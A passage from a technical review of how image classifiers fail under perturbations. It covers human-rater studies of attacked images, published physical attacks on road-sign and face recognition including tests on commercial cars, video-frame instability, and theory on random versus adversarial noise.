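| Latent noise, 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One concept switched | 1 | 42.7 | 45.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two concepts switched | 2 | 58.4 | 60.9 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Five concepts switched | 5 | 77.7 | 80.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

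The bottleneck did not make predictions more stable. On the bird images, the bottleneck model's predicted labels changed slightly more often than the standard classifier's at every perturbation strength, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts were switched. In searches for the worst perturbation, the bottleneck model was more robust than the standard classifier to attacks on the latent code but less robust to attacks on the concepts.

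On CUB, latent noise of 0.3 changed an average of 2.14 of the 15 concepts and altered 74.6% of the standard classifier's labels, while switching two concepts directly altered 58.4%. Latent noise probably also changes features that the 15 concepts do not cover.

These rates are not error rates. Bird species differ in the kind of attribute that the perturbation switches, so a bird with five altered attributes may belong to another species, and a good classifier should then change its answer. A truck with a few altered attributes is still a truck, which may explain much of the large difference between the two data sets. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute that difference to how well separated the classes are.

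### Generator artefacts and changed objects

The main objection to generated test images is that the edit may have changed the object, as the birds illustrate, or that the generator may have left faint traces, absent from photographs, that cause the error.

An experimenter can test for traces by running the generator without the edit. If the network fails on the unedited reconstruction of a photograph, the edit did not cause the failure. For renderers, ordinary views serve as this control. Accuracy on these views was 83.2% for Alcorn and colleagues, which supports their result, but 13.4% for the mug of Leclerc and colleagues, which weakens theirs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compare generated images with other generated images, which controls for traces common to all of them but not for traces that grow with the perturbation.

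StarGAN does not reproduce a face exactly even when no attribute changes, so Qiu and colleagues first searched for an adjusted input whose reconstruction was as close as possible to the original photograph. This step reduces the reconstruction error but does not measure how much of the attack's success comes from the error that remains.

Accidental traces might confuse a network, but they are unlikely to push it towards one wrong class, chosen in advance from a thousand, in 97.8% of attacks. The search used by Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues must therefore be responsible for most of their result. The search could still work by hiding a fine pattern in the image, much like additive noise, rather than by changing the pose or the background. It could also add something resembling the target class to the scene, which would make the network's answer partly right.

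Replicating a test with real objects avoids the generator. Leclerc and colleagues show that this is feasible for rendered scenes, because the parameters specify where everything should go. A latent code doesn't specify this, so experimenters who use generative models depend more on people to confirm the label. Stronger attacks can preserve the original object less well. When Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues selected images for high confidence in the target class, more of them fooled other networks, but their score for similarity to the original object in a user study fell from 0.97 to 0.88.

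## Tests with human observers

Noise within a budget of 8/255 is too faint to hide an object in a photograph, so researchers can usually assume that the original label still applies. They cannot assume this for fog, recolouring or a generated background. For example, limiting the density of fog does not guarantee that people can still see a bus behind it.

Tests with human observers measure whether people still give the image its original label, whether they notice the change, and whether they make the same errors as the network. These are separate questions. Thick fog obviously changes a picture of a bus, but people can still see the bus, while a generated photograph may look unaltered and show the wrong animal.

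### Correcting a failure rate for changed labels

Suppose a network fails to give the original label on 60 of 100 perturbed images, and people reject that label on 20 of the 100. A failure is valid only if people still accept the label. If all 20 rejected images are among the network's 60 failures, 40 valid failures remain. If none of them are, all 60 are valid. In general, if the network fails on a share F of the images and people reject the label on a share R, the share of valid failures V satisfies

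max(0, F − R) ≤ V ≤ min(F, 1 − R).

To narrow this range, the experimenter has to know which images people rejected. If the rejections were independent of the network's failures, about 12 of the 20 rejected images would be among the network's 60 failures, leaving about 48 valid failures. A worst-case test favours settings that hide the object, so the overlap is probably larger and the number of valid failures closer to 40.

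The experimenter can also discard the rejected images and compute an error rate on the other 80. This rate lies between 50% (40/80) and 75% (60/80), so discarding images can raise or lower the error rate. It rises if the network gave the original label to many images in which people no longer saw the object, perhaps by relying on the background.

### The 2023 labelling study

The labelling study by Kaufmann and colleagues provides figures for this correction. The table shows the raters' majority votes for each attack, in per cent. The last column is the remainder after the other two, presumably wrong labels and split votes.

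| Images | Correct label | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Gabor | 93.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| JPEG | 93.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Pixel | 92.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Elastic | 92.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Wood | 91.4 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Snow | 90.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Glitch | 80.2 | 16.0 | 3.8 |

Kaufmann and colleagues print an average of 91.2% for the attacked images, although the eight rows average 90.75%.

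Even for Glitch, changed labels cannot explain most of the failures of an ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy under that attack was 0.4%, so F is 99.6%. With R at 19.8%, valid failures make up between 79.8% and 80.2% of all images. The correction matters more for a network that partly resists an attack. The noise-trained ViT-base had an accuracy of 47.2% under Wood, so its valid failures make up between 44.2% and 52.8% of all images. Both calculations are approximate because the raters saw images from 200 classes and the networks were tested on 1,000.

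The rating task probably made the images look more recognisable than they were. The instructions told raters that one of the listed labels was present and asked them to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary. A rater who could make out only a furry shape might have picked the one plausible animal on the list.

Small differences between the rows mean little. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 images per row. With that many images, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points for most attacks. Raters also marked clean images as corrupted or ambiguous seven times as often as JPEG-attacked ones. A JPEG attack is unlikely to make an image clearer, so the rows may come from different images or raters with different habits.

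### How SCOOTER tests whether people notice

Many attacks without a norm limit come with the claim that people will not notice the change. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, developed a procedure to test that claim and applied it to six attacks. They start from an image x with exactly one correct label, which the network f gives, and a changed image x′ = T(x), where no Lp norm limits the change to the pixels. They call x′ an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

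- **Semantic preservation:** the label that people most often give is the same for x and x′.
- **Attack success:** f(x′) differs from that label.
- **Imperceptibility:** on average, people rate changed images and original images as equally real, to within a tolerance Δ.

Song and colleagues' earlier definition had no imperceptibility condition and did not require an original photograph. The new condition compares averages, so it describes an attack as a whole better than it describes any single image.

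Fazlija and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a paid survey service, and accepted only those who reported fluent English and normal colour vision. They then screened them in three stages:

1. Participants identified digits in five colour-blindness plates. One mistake disqualified them.
2. They saw six pairs of images and had to pick the edited image in at least five.
3. In the main task, they rated 106 images, six of which were attention checks. Failing two checks excluded their ratings.

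Screening removed 38 of the 128 people invited for the first attack: 17 failed the colour test, 16 the pairs and 5 the attention checks. Another 16 dropped out or had technical problems, leaving 74. Across the six attacks, 346 people completed the task.

Each participant viewed a random selection of 50 real and 50 attacked photographs one at a time, rating each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The real photographs came from 2,966 ImageNet validation images that Fazlija and colleagues had checked by hand for watermarks, filters and other signs of editing. The attacked ones had all fooled a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ noise.

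### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test looks for a difference between two averages. If it finds none, the averages may be equal, or the study may have had too few raters. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used two one-sided tests, which put the burden of proof on the attack. They first fitted a statistical model that allows for the random assignment of images to raters, and estimated the gap

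Δ = (mean rating of real images) − (mean rating of attacked images).

An attack passes only if one test rules out a gap below −0.2 and another rules out a gap above +0.2, each at the 5% level.

Fazlija and colleagues used simulations to set the tolerance of 0.2. For each of the first three attacks, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and measured how much the average rating of real images varied. For the most variable attack, the average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. The tolerance therefore reflects how much ratings fluctuate between groups, not how large a difference matters in practice.

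The table includes a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which was tested later and is designed to fool networks the attacker cannot access. SemAdv is an early recolouring method, not the face-editing attack of Qiu and colleagues.

| Attack | Type | Success against the network (%) | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
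| cAdv | Colour | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | Transfer | 3.6 | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

None of the seven attacks passed. The smallest gap was five times the tolerance, so a moderately looser tolerance would not have changed the result. The two attacks with the smallest gaps also fooled the network least often.

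The result applies to these attacks against a network that resists faint noise. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that such a network may force an attack to make more obvious changes, and that subtler ones might work against an ordinary network. Their participants had also been trained on examples and were looking for edits, which made them suspicious of genuine photographs too. In the AdvPP experiment, real images averaged only 0.59, and people spent about 8 seconds on each image, compared with about 6 in the colour experiments. Someone glancing at the same images for another reason would probably notice less.

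Automatic substitutes for human raters were unreliable. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 vision-language model, the images and nearly the same instructions as the human raters. It rated 94.7% of the NCF images as modified but only 29.5% of the AdvPP images. NCF ranked best on a combined score from eight standard image-quality measures, although people found its images the least convincing.

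Noticing a change is also different from identifying it. In *DistortBench* (2026), three people tried to name the distortion in 256 images covering 27 types. Their majority vote was always right for Gaussian blur and multiplicative noise, but right for only 37.5% of images with white noise and 25% of oversaturated ones. White noise is easy to see, so they may have confused it with another kind of noise. Each percentage is rough because there were fewer than ten images per type on average. The gap between people and vision-language models was largest for images that a noise-removal filter had smoothed too much. People identified this distortion correctly in 83.3% of cases, while the models averaged 26.2%.

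### What imperceptibility adds when the concern is reliability

Imperceptibility matters when a person also looks at the image, for example to approve an upload or check a passport photograph, because an attacker must then fool both the person and the network. Visible changes are acceptable when testing whether a classifier works in bad weather, because real fog is visible too. Most of the attacks in the 2023 labelling study are easy to see, but people still named the object in about nine out of ten images. An attack that fails SCOOTER's test can therefore still reveal genuine classifier errors.

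If people compare an image with its original and see no difference, they will give both the same label, so their failure to notice a change can be indirect evidence that the label was preserved. SCOOTER's ratings do not support this inference, because participants judged whether each image looked edited without seeing its original. An attack that replaced every photograph of a cat with an unedited photograph of a dog would change every label without affecting the ratings.

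The definition excludes such cases by requiring semantic preservation, but Fazlija and colleagues did not ask participants to name the objects. This matters most for ACA, whose outputs they describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with an abstract version of the main object. About 53% of the ACA images that people rated also fooled all four of the other networks they tested, compared with 1.4% for SemAdv. The networks may share a weakness that ACA exploits, or the objects may no longer be recognisable. Without human labels, ACA's 42.8% success rate is only an upper limit on its rate of valid failures.

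### Whether people and networks make the same errors

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues had people and networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The best networks of the time matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the distorted sets, but they still misclassified different images than people did.

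The usual measure is error consistency,

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

where o is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. For example, let a person and a network each classify 80% of the images correctly. With unrelated errors they would agree in this sense on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If half of each one's errors fall on the same images, o is 80% and κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Identical sets of errors give a κ of 1.

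A later comparison shows further gains in accuracy. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that web training images already contain blur, noise and compression, so they built six artificial distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials in total. In each trial, they saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. The best of 58 vision models matched or outperformed the best students.

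Despite this result, people may be unable to recognise some of the distorted images, because Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer would be reduced to guessing. When people can only guess, a network that answers correctly is using information that they cannot, and a wrong answer is not a failure on a recognisable object. Many of the networks had also trained on ImageNet, the source of the underlying photographs. Li and colleagues also found that the images were difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but both models date from 2024.

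Human accuracy can also put different distortions on a common scale, which the severity levels of corruption benchmarks do not. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, did this with the 2021 data. For each setting of a distortion, they computed

Δ = (mean logit accuracy, distorted − mean logit accuracy, undistorted) / s,

where the logit of an accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)) and s is the standard deviation of the logits for undistorted images. A more negative Δ means that people found the setting harder. In 11 of the 65 settings, human accuracy was not significantly above the 1/16 expected from guessing, so network errors there are not valid failures by the standard above. Only four people saw each setting, which makes the individual scores imprecise.

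People's patterns of error depended much more on this difficulty than on the type of distortion. At matched difficulty, the vision-language models resembled people most consistently, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. Xu and colleagues contradict themselves on the other networks. In their abstract, they write that convolutional networks resemble people more than vision transformers do under milder distortions and less under stronger ones, but in their introduction they write the reverse.

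Low agreement between a network and people has one practical advantage when a person reviews the network's answers. The reviewer can correct its errors on images that people find easy, but will not notice errors that people share.

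## Physical objects, video and systems in use

When a camera is mounted on a moving car, distance, angle, light and the camera's own processing change from frame to frame. A perturbation placed in the scene must still mislead the network despite these changes. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) list lighting, viewing angle and the limits of printing among the constraints on such attacks.

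### What survives the camera

Faint additive noise is poorly suited to attacks on physical objects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that a camera's sensor may not register very small changes, and that an attacker who alters a road sign cannot also alter the background. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) add in *Shadows can be Dangerous* that cameras have trouble capturing noise patterns from far away.

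If a sign is 200 pixels wide in a close photograph and 20 pixels wide in a distant one, each distant pixel averages about 100 of the close ones. If noise moves each of those 100 pixels up or down at random by 8 of the 255 brightness steps, their average typically moves by only 0.8 of a step.

Printed noise can still work at short range. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images in 2016, photographed them with a phone and found that the photographs still fooled a network, according to Zhong and colleagues. But most noise attacks alter only digital images. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists 50 classical attack methods, mainly digital ones, and marks only two as physical.

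A sticker or shadow covers a large area with strong contrast, so it survives this averaging. Attackers therefore usually confine a visible change to part of the object and search for the version that works best on average over many views.

### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, designed patterned eyeglass frames to mislead face recognition. They started from VGG-Face, the network that Fawzi and Frossard tested with black rectangles. To make it recognise people who could wear the frames, they trained new final layers on about 40 photographs per person. One version recognised 10 people with 97.43% accuracy on new photographs, and the other recognised 143 people with 96.75% accuracy.

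Three of the researchers wore the frames, whose patterns came from a search with full access to the networks. When they tried to avoid recognition, they succeeded at least 80% of the time. When they tried to pass as a particular other person, the success rates in three examples were 87.87%, 88% and 16.13%.

The overview of these results gives no rate for plain frames of the same shape. The results for avoiding recognition need that control, because Karahan and colleagues found that covering the eye region disrupts VGG-Face even without a special pattern. The impersonation results are better evidence that the pattern matters. If plain frames caused errors spread evenly over the other people, one error in nine (about 11%) would identify the wearer as a given target in the smaller network, and one in 142 (about 0.7%) in the larger. Rates near 88% are far above both, but 16.13% is not far above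 11%.

Eykholt and colleagues describe the conditions of the eyeglass tests as relatively stable, with little variation in pose, distance or light. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later claimed in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019) that a new method produced more robust frames.

### Altered road signs

Eykholt and colleagues worked in a less controlled setting, with road signs, and attacked two small classifiers they trained themselves. LISA-CNN has four layers, covers 17 common American signs and classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN covers German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and reached 95.7% accuracy.

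For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (up to 60 degrees). For the drive-by tests, a phone on a car filmed the approach from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and the network classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded on an image if the network gave a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. They counted only positions from which the network recognised the unaltered sign.

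| Alteration | Network | Success, stationary (%) | Success, drive-by (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 100 | 100 |
| Poster over a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | 73.3 | Not reported |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 66.7 | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 100 | 84.8 |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | 80 | 87.5 |

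The unaltered sign controls for distance and angle, but not for the presence of a sticker. Eykholt and colleagues report no test with a harmless sticker of the same size, so the results do not show how often ordinary graffiti would cause an error. The results do show that the search had an effect, because an arbitrary sticker would be unlikely to produce the chosen wrong answer from every position.

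The attack with graffiti-like stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, and four of those were at 5 feet, the closest distance, so moving farther away did not always make the attack less effective.

The researchers also cut the sign out of each picture by hand, whereas a car needs a detector, a network that finds and labels objects in the whole scene. With roughly random crops instead, the abstract stickers produced the chosen answer in about 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and an error of some kind in 90% and 100%, respectively. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which these altered signs did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues reply that an improved version of their method did fool a detector.

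The original result is reproducible on the original network. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reports that LISA-CNN recognised every unaltered sign in a new set of photographs and misclassified every attacked one, 95.6% of them as the class the attacker chose. But later work still relies on this small network. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses only LISA-CNN, on the grounds that it is the most common choice and that the ideas should apply equally to other models.

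### Shadows on signs

A shadow changes how a sign looks without adding material to it. Zhong and colleagues model the shadow as a triangle in which they multiply each pixel's lightness by a factor k and leave its colour unchanged. In 400 photographs of real shadows, the average factor was 0.43. Once k is fixed, the perturbation has six parameters, the coordinates of the triangle's three corners. Their search over these coordinates uses the network's confidence scores and doesn't need its gradients.

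The tests used LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN and excluded signs that were already dark. With k = 0.43, the search found a triangular shadow that caused misclassification for 98.23% of the American signs and 90.47% of the German ones. Successful searches took an average of about 91 and 127 queries, respectively. With a fainter shadow (k = 0.70), the success rates were 72.71% and 66.73%.

In the physical tests, the researchers filmed while approaching the sign and measured the share of frames the network misclassified. Outdoors, with a piece of cardboard casting the shadow, the network misread a 25-mile-per-hour sign in all 220 frames, and as 35 miles per hour in 95.91% of them. In a dark stairwell lit by a flashlight, it misread at least 95 of 100 frames for each of four signs. As in the earlier road sign tests, the researchers marked the sign's position by hand.

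In one simulation, Zhong and colleagues came close to testing a harmless shadow, but they report no physical test of one. They fixed a virtual piece of cardboard in front of a German 30-kilometre-per-hour sign and moved the sun. The network classified the sign correctly until 8:28:07 in the morning, misclassified it for less than three minutes, and then classified it correctly again. Across the eight simulated signs, the errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. The exact position of the shadow therefore affects the classification, at least in digital images.

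Training with randomly placed shadows raised the attack's failure rate from 1.73% to 40.93% on the American signs and from 9.53% to 25.57% on the German ones, but the attack still succeeded on most signs in both sets. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attack depends on a single strong light source, so it works poorly in dim or diffuse light.

### Four cars on sale

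For years it was unclear whether such results applied to products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reported a broader test.

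They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, which they call C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, for five functions in total. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, one of them from Eykholt and colleagues. Since they had no access to the cars' software, they designed the altered signs against two public detectors and relied on the signs also causing errors in the cars. Three methods, two detectors and five functions give 30 combinations.

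Each car passed each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign or just as it passes a speed limit sign.

All five functions worked every time with unaltered signs. Only two of the 30 combinations of function and altered sign (6.67%) hid the sign, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested their attacks on other networks. The manufacturers' systems were therefore usually much harder to fool than the academic ones, but C2's stop-sign function failed in all three runs with two of the six altered signs.

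Wang and colleagues say that they cannot calculate the statistical significance of a single combination because all three runs had the same outcome. But three unsuccessful runs still give an exact upper bound of 63% on the true success rate, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably change little, since each run gives the car several chances to detect the sign.

They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because they count all sales of five brands, including one they did not test, and assume that one model represents its whole brand.

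### Memory across frames

To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues tested how long a car keeps a sign detection in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still kept the detection after 60 seconds in every run, while ordinary object tracking typically keeps one for less than three seconds. C1 kept no detection after 20 seconds.

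With such a memory, hiding a sign requires the attack to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the chance of success at each moment is f and there are m independent moments, the sign stays hidden with probability

f^m, where m = d / (v × t).

Here d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to detect and store the sign. The car needs to detect a false sign only once for the attack to succeed, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. If f is 50% and m is 5, hiding a real sign succeeds 3.1% of the time and creating a false one 96.9%.

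Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula, with a separate rate for each distance range, to new measurements of hidden stop signs. The table compares the attack's average success rate per frame with its predicted success rate against a car with memory, both in per cent. "Own network" is the detector that the attack was designed for, and "other networks" is the average over six other detectors.

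| Method | Own network, per frame | Own network, with memory | Other networks, per frame | Other networks, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| Method from 2019 | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| Method from 2022 | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

An attack fails if it works poorly over even one range of distances. Eykholt and colleagues' method hid the sign from the network it was designed against in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

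The formula probably exaggerates the effect of memory, because it treats successive moments as independent. A sticker that has just fooled the detector is likely to fool it again a moment later, so fooling it continuously is more likely than the formula predicts.

The slow driving also gave the cars more time to detect the signs. A car that can detect a sign from 50 metres has about 22 seconds to do so at 5 miles per hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30. For an attack that succeeds 90% of the time in each one-second interval, the formula gives a success rate of about 9% at the lower speed and 68% at the higher. The 6.67% figure may therefore be too low for ordinary roads.

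Memory cannot explain the differences between the four cars either. C1 had no lasting memory and resisted every attack, while C2 had one and was the only car that failed. The manufacturers' detectors may differ from the public ones in ways that matter more than memory. Wang and colleagues tested the cars only against attacks that hide signs, so the greater danger from false signs remains a prediction.

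### Neighbouring video frames

Networks also make errors when nobody has altered anything. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, measured how often a classifier fails on one of several video frames that look alike to people. Their test has four steps:

1. Pick one frame at random from each video, the anchor frame.
2. Take up to ten frames before it and ten after it, which covers about 0.3 seconds in each direction.
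3. Have people discard any frame that looks different from the anchor or has the wrong label.
4. Compare accuracy on the anchor frames with accuracy on the worst frame from each group, so that one error makes the whole group count as wrong.

Four trained reviewers checked 71,660 pairs of frames and kept about 81%. The resulting test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, have 1,109 and 2,030 anchor frames. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Fine-tuned" means the network was trained further on video frames.

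| Network | Vid, anchor | Vid, worst frame | YTBB, anchor | YTBB, worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 67.5 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained with JPEG compression | 68.8 | 53.2 | 62.3 | 45.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained against L∞ noise | 54.3 | 40.8 | 53.6 | 43.2 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 80.8 | 65.7 | 91.4 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned | 84.8 | 70.2 | 92.9 | 84.7 |

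Even the best network lost 14.6 points on the first set and 8.2 on the second. Without human review, it would have lost only slightly more (16.2 and 10.0 points), so most of the errors occur on frames that people consider similar.

A drop of this size can occur even if the network fails on far fewer than 15% of frames. If a network had an independent 1% chance of error on each of 20 frames, it would make at least one error in 18% of groups. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues, with a less strict measure and no human review, found a loss of only about 3% for the best classifiers. The worst-frame measure suits a system that acts on single frames, but an occasional miss would not matter for a car that remembers a stop sign after one correct detection.

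Training against noise gave some protection. On the first set, the noise-trained network lost 13.5 points, while VGG-11, an ordinary network with slightly higher accuracy on the anchor frames, lost 16.0. On the second set, it lost 10.4 points, while ordinary networks of similar accuracy lost about 16. Shankar and colleagues describe the gain as a modest 3%, which fits the first set better than the second. The networks differ in design, so noise training may not explain the whole difference.

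Detectors had the same problem. On the first set, one detector's score for finding and labelling objects fell from 62.8 to 48.8 out of 100. Its score for finding them, regardless of label, fell from 76.6 to 64.2, so it also got worse at locating objects.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Neighbouring video frames differ slightly in object position, blur and compression at the same time. Shankar and colleagues considered whether compression caused the drop, but training with JPEG compression did not reduce it. This is only indirect evidence, because video compression leaves different artefacts, which the training may not have covered. With simulated fog, by contrast, an experimenter can change only the fog.

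The cause of a failure is even harder to find in a commercial car. When C2 did not display a stop sign, its detector may have missed the sign or a later stage may have rejected a correct but uncertain detection, and the display does not show which happened.

Experimenters could control these tests better by driving past the same sign with no sticker, with a plain sticker of the same size, and with the optimised sticker, in random order. But each extra condition takes time, and the light changes as the test goes on. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for 14 signs with three runs each, and estimate that 30 runs would take at least ten hours.

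Controlled drives cannot measure how often shadows, graffiti or fog make cars miss signs in ordinary traffic, because the experimenter chooses what the car encounters. Estimating that rate requires a representative record of journeys that includes the signs the cars missed. Even then, a higher rate of missed signs in fog would not by itself show that fog was the cause, because fog tends to come with weak light, wet lenses and slower driving.

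## Mathematical results and certificates

Experiments show how a network behaves on the perturbations tested. A theorem can cover every perturbation in a family, or every possible classifier, but only under assumptions that real networks and photographs may not meet.

### Random directions and the √d factor

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived the rule that random noise must be about √d times larger than adversarial noise to change a classifier's answer, where d is the number of entries in the image. They also studied an intermediate case, where an attacker searches for the worst perturbation inside a random subspace. A subspace of dimension m contains every combination of m fixed patterns, each added to the image at any strength. The perturbation is random noise when m is 1 and ordinary adversarial noise when m equals d.

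The result is easy to derive for a linear classifier with two classes. Let the sign of the score s(x) = w·x + b decide the class. Adding r to the image changes the score by w·r, so the most efficient perturbation points along w. The smallest one that brings the score to zero has an L2 norm of

|s(x)| / ‖w‖.

If r has to stay inside a subspace S, only the part of w that lies in S can help. This part is the projection P_S w, and the smallest successful perturbation has a norm of

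|s(x)| / ‖P_S w‖.

Restricting the perturbation to the subspace S therefore makes it larger by a factor of ‖w‖ / ‖P_S w‖. A random subspace has m of the d dimensions, so ‖P_S w‖² is on average m/d of ‖w‖². The factor is therefore about √(d/m), or about √d for a single random direction.

The factor falls quickly as the subspace grows, and is 10 when m is only 1% of d. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that invisible noise can fool a network even when it is overwhelmingly random, with only a small adversarial part.

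The boundary between two classes of a deep network is curved, so the theorem for networks needs a further assumption. To define curvature, Fawzi and colleagues look for the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point and stays on one side of it. They take the smallest such radius over both sides and all points, and the curvature κ is 1 divided by that radius. The √(d/m) rule holds, up to constants and with high probability, if

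κ × (distance from the image to the boundary) ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d),

where ζ depends on m and on the tolerated chance of failure. A smaller subspace requires a flatter boundary.

They tested the rule on four networks, with m from d down to d/100. The measured factor averaged 1.00 to 1.04 times √(d/m) for two ImageNet networks and at most 1.10 times for two smaller ones. Because κ is difficult to measure in so many dimensions, they plotted two-dimensional slices instead. The boundaries in these slices looked almost flat except where several classes met.

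### What the factor predicts for an operation with few parameters

For small settings, an operation with m parameters changes the image by approximately

T_r(x) − x ≈ r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + … + r_m v_m,

where v₁ is the change per unit of the first parameter, and so on. To first order, then, the operation moves the image within an m-dimensional subspace. If that subspace were random, an operation with six parameters would have a factor of √(150,528/6), or about 158. By the calculation used earlier for the black boxes, the operation would have to change the image by about 0.43 of its norm to cause an error in CaffeNet. With 10,000 parameters, which is closer to an optimised fog or snow attack, the factor would be 3.9 and the required change about 1%.

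This is a heuristic, and no theorem supports it for real operations. It is imprecise even for random subspaces of this size. For a linear classifier, the proved bounds at 90% probability on the factor for six dimensions are about 86 and 430 with two classes, and 60 and 1,360 with 1,000 classes. For a curved boundary, the condition above requires a radius of curvature over 900,000 times the distance to the boundary. Six dimensions out of 150,528 is about 1/25,000, far below the 1/100 at which the systematic tests stopped.

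The factor for real operations can be smaller than the heuristic predicts because their directions are not random. In the linear case, the exact factor is 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and the subspace. In the four-pixel whale-or-turtle example, changes of brightness and contrast span a two-dimensional subspace that contains almost all of w, and the factor is 1.02. A random two-dimensional subspace would typically give √2, or about 1.41. Alignment can matter much more with 150,528 entries, where raising the cosine from 0.006 to 0.1 lowers the factor from 158 to 10.

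Fawzi and colleagues give one example with a structured subspace, built from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, with d/m equal to 228. They found an invisible combination of these copies that changed a network's classification. They point out that this example departs from their theory, although placing the words at random may make the subspace behave like a random one.

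An operation can also change pixels by a large amount within its natural limits. Halving the brightness, for example, changes an image by 0.5 of its norm, more than the 0.43 in the estimate for six parameters. At that size, the first-order approximation may no longer hold. The directions v₁ to v_m change as an object turns or fog thickens, and the image leaves the original subspace.

### When resisting one family excludes another

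Training against one kind of perturbation sometimes makes a network more vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this is unavoidable in a simple statistical model. In this model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with a fixed probability of at least one half. The other d features are weak, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is a constant divided by √d.

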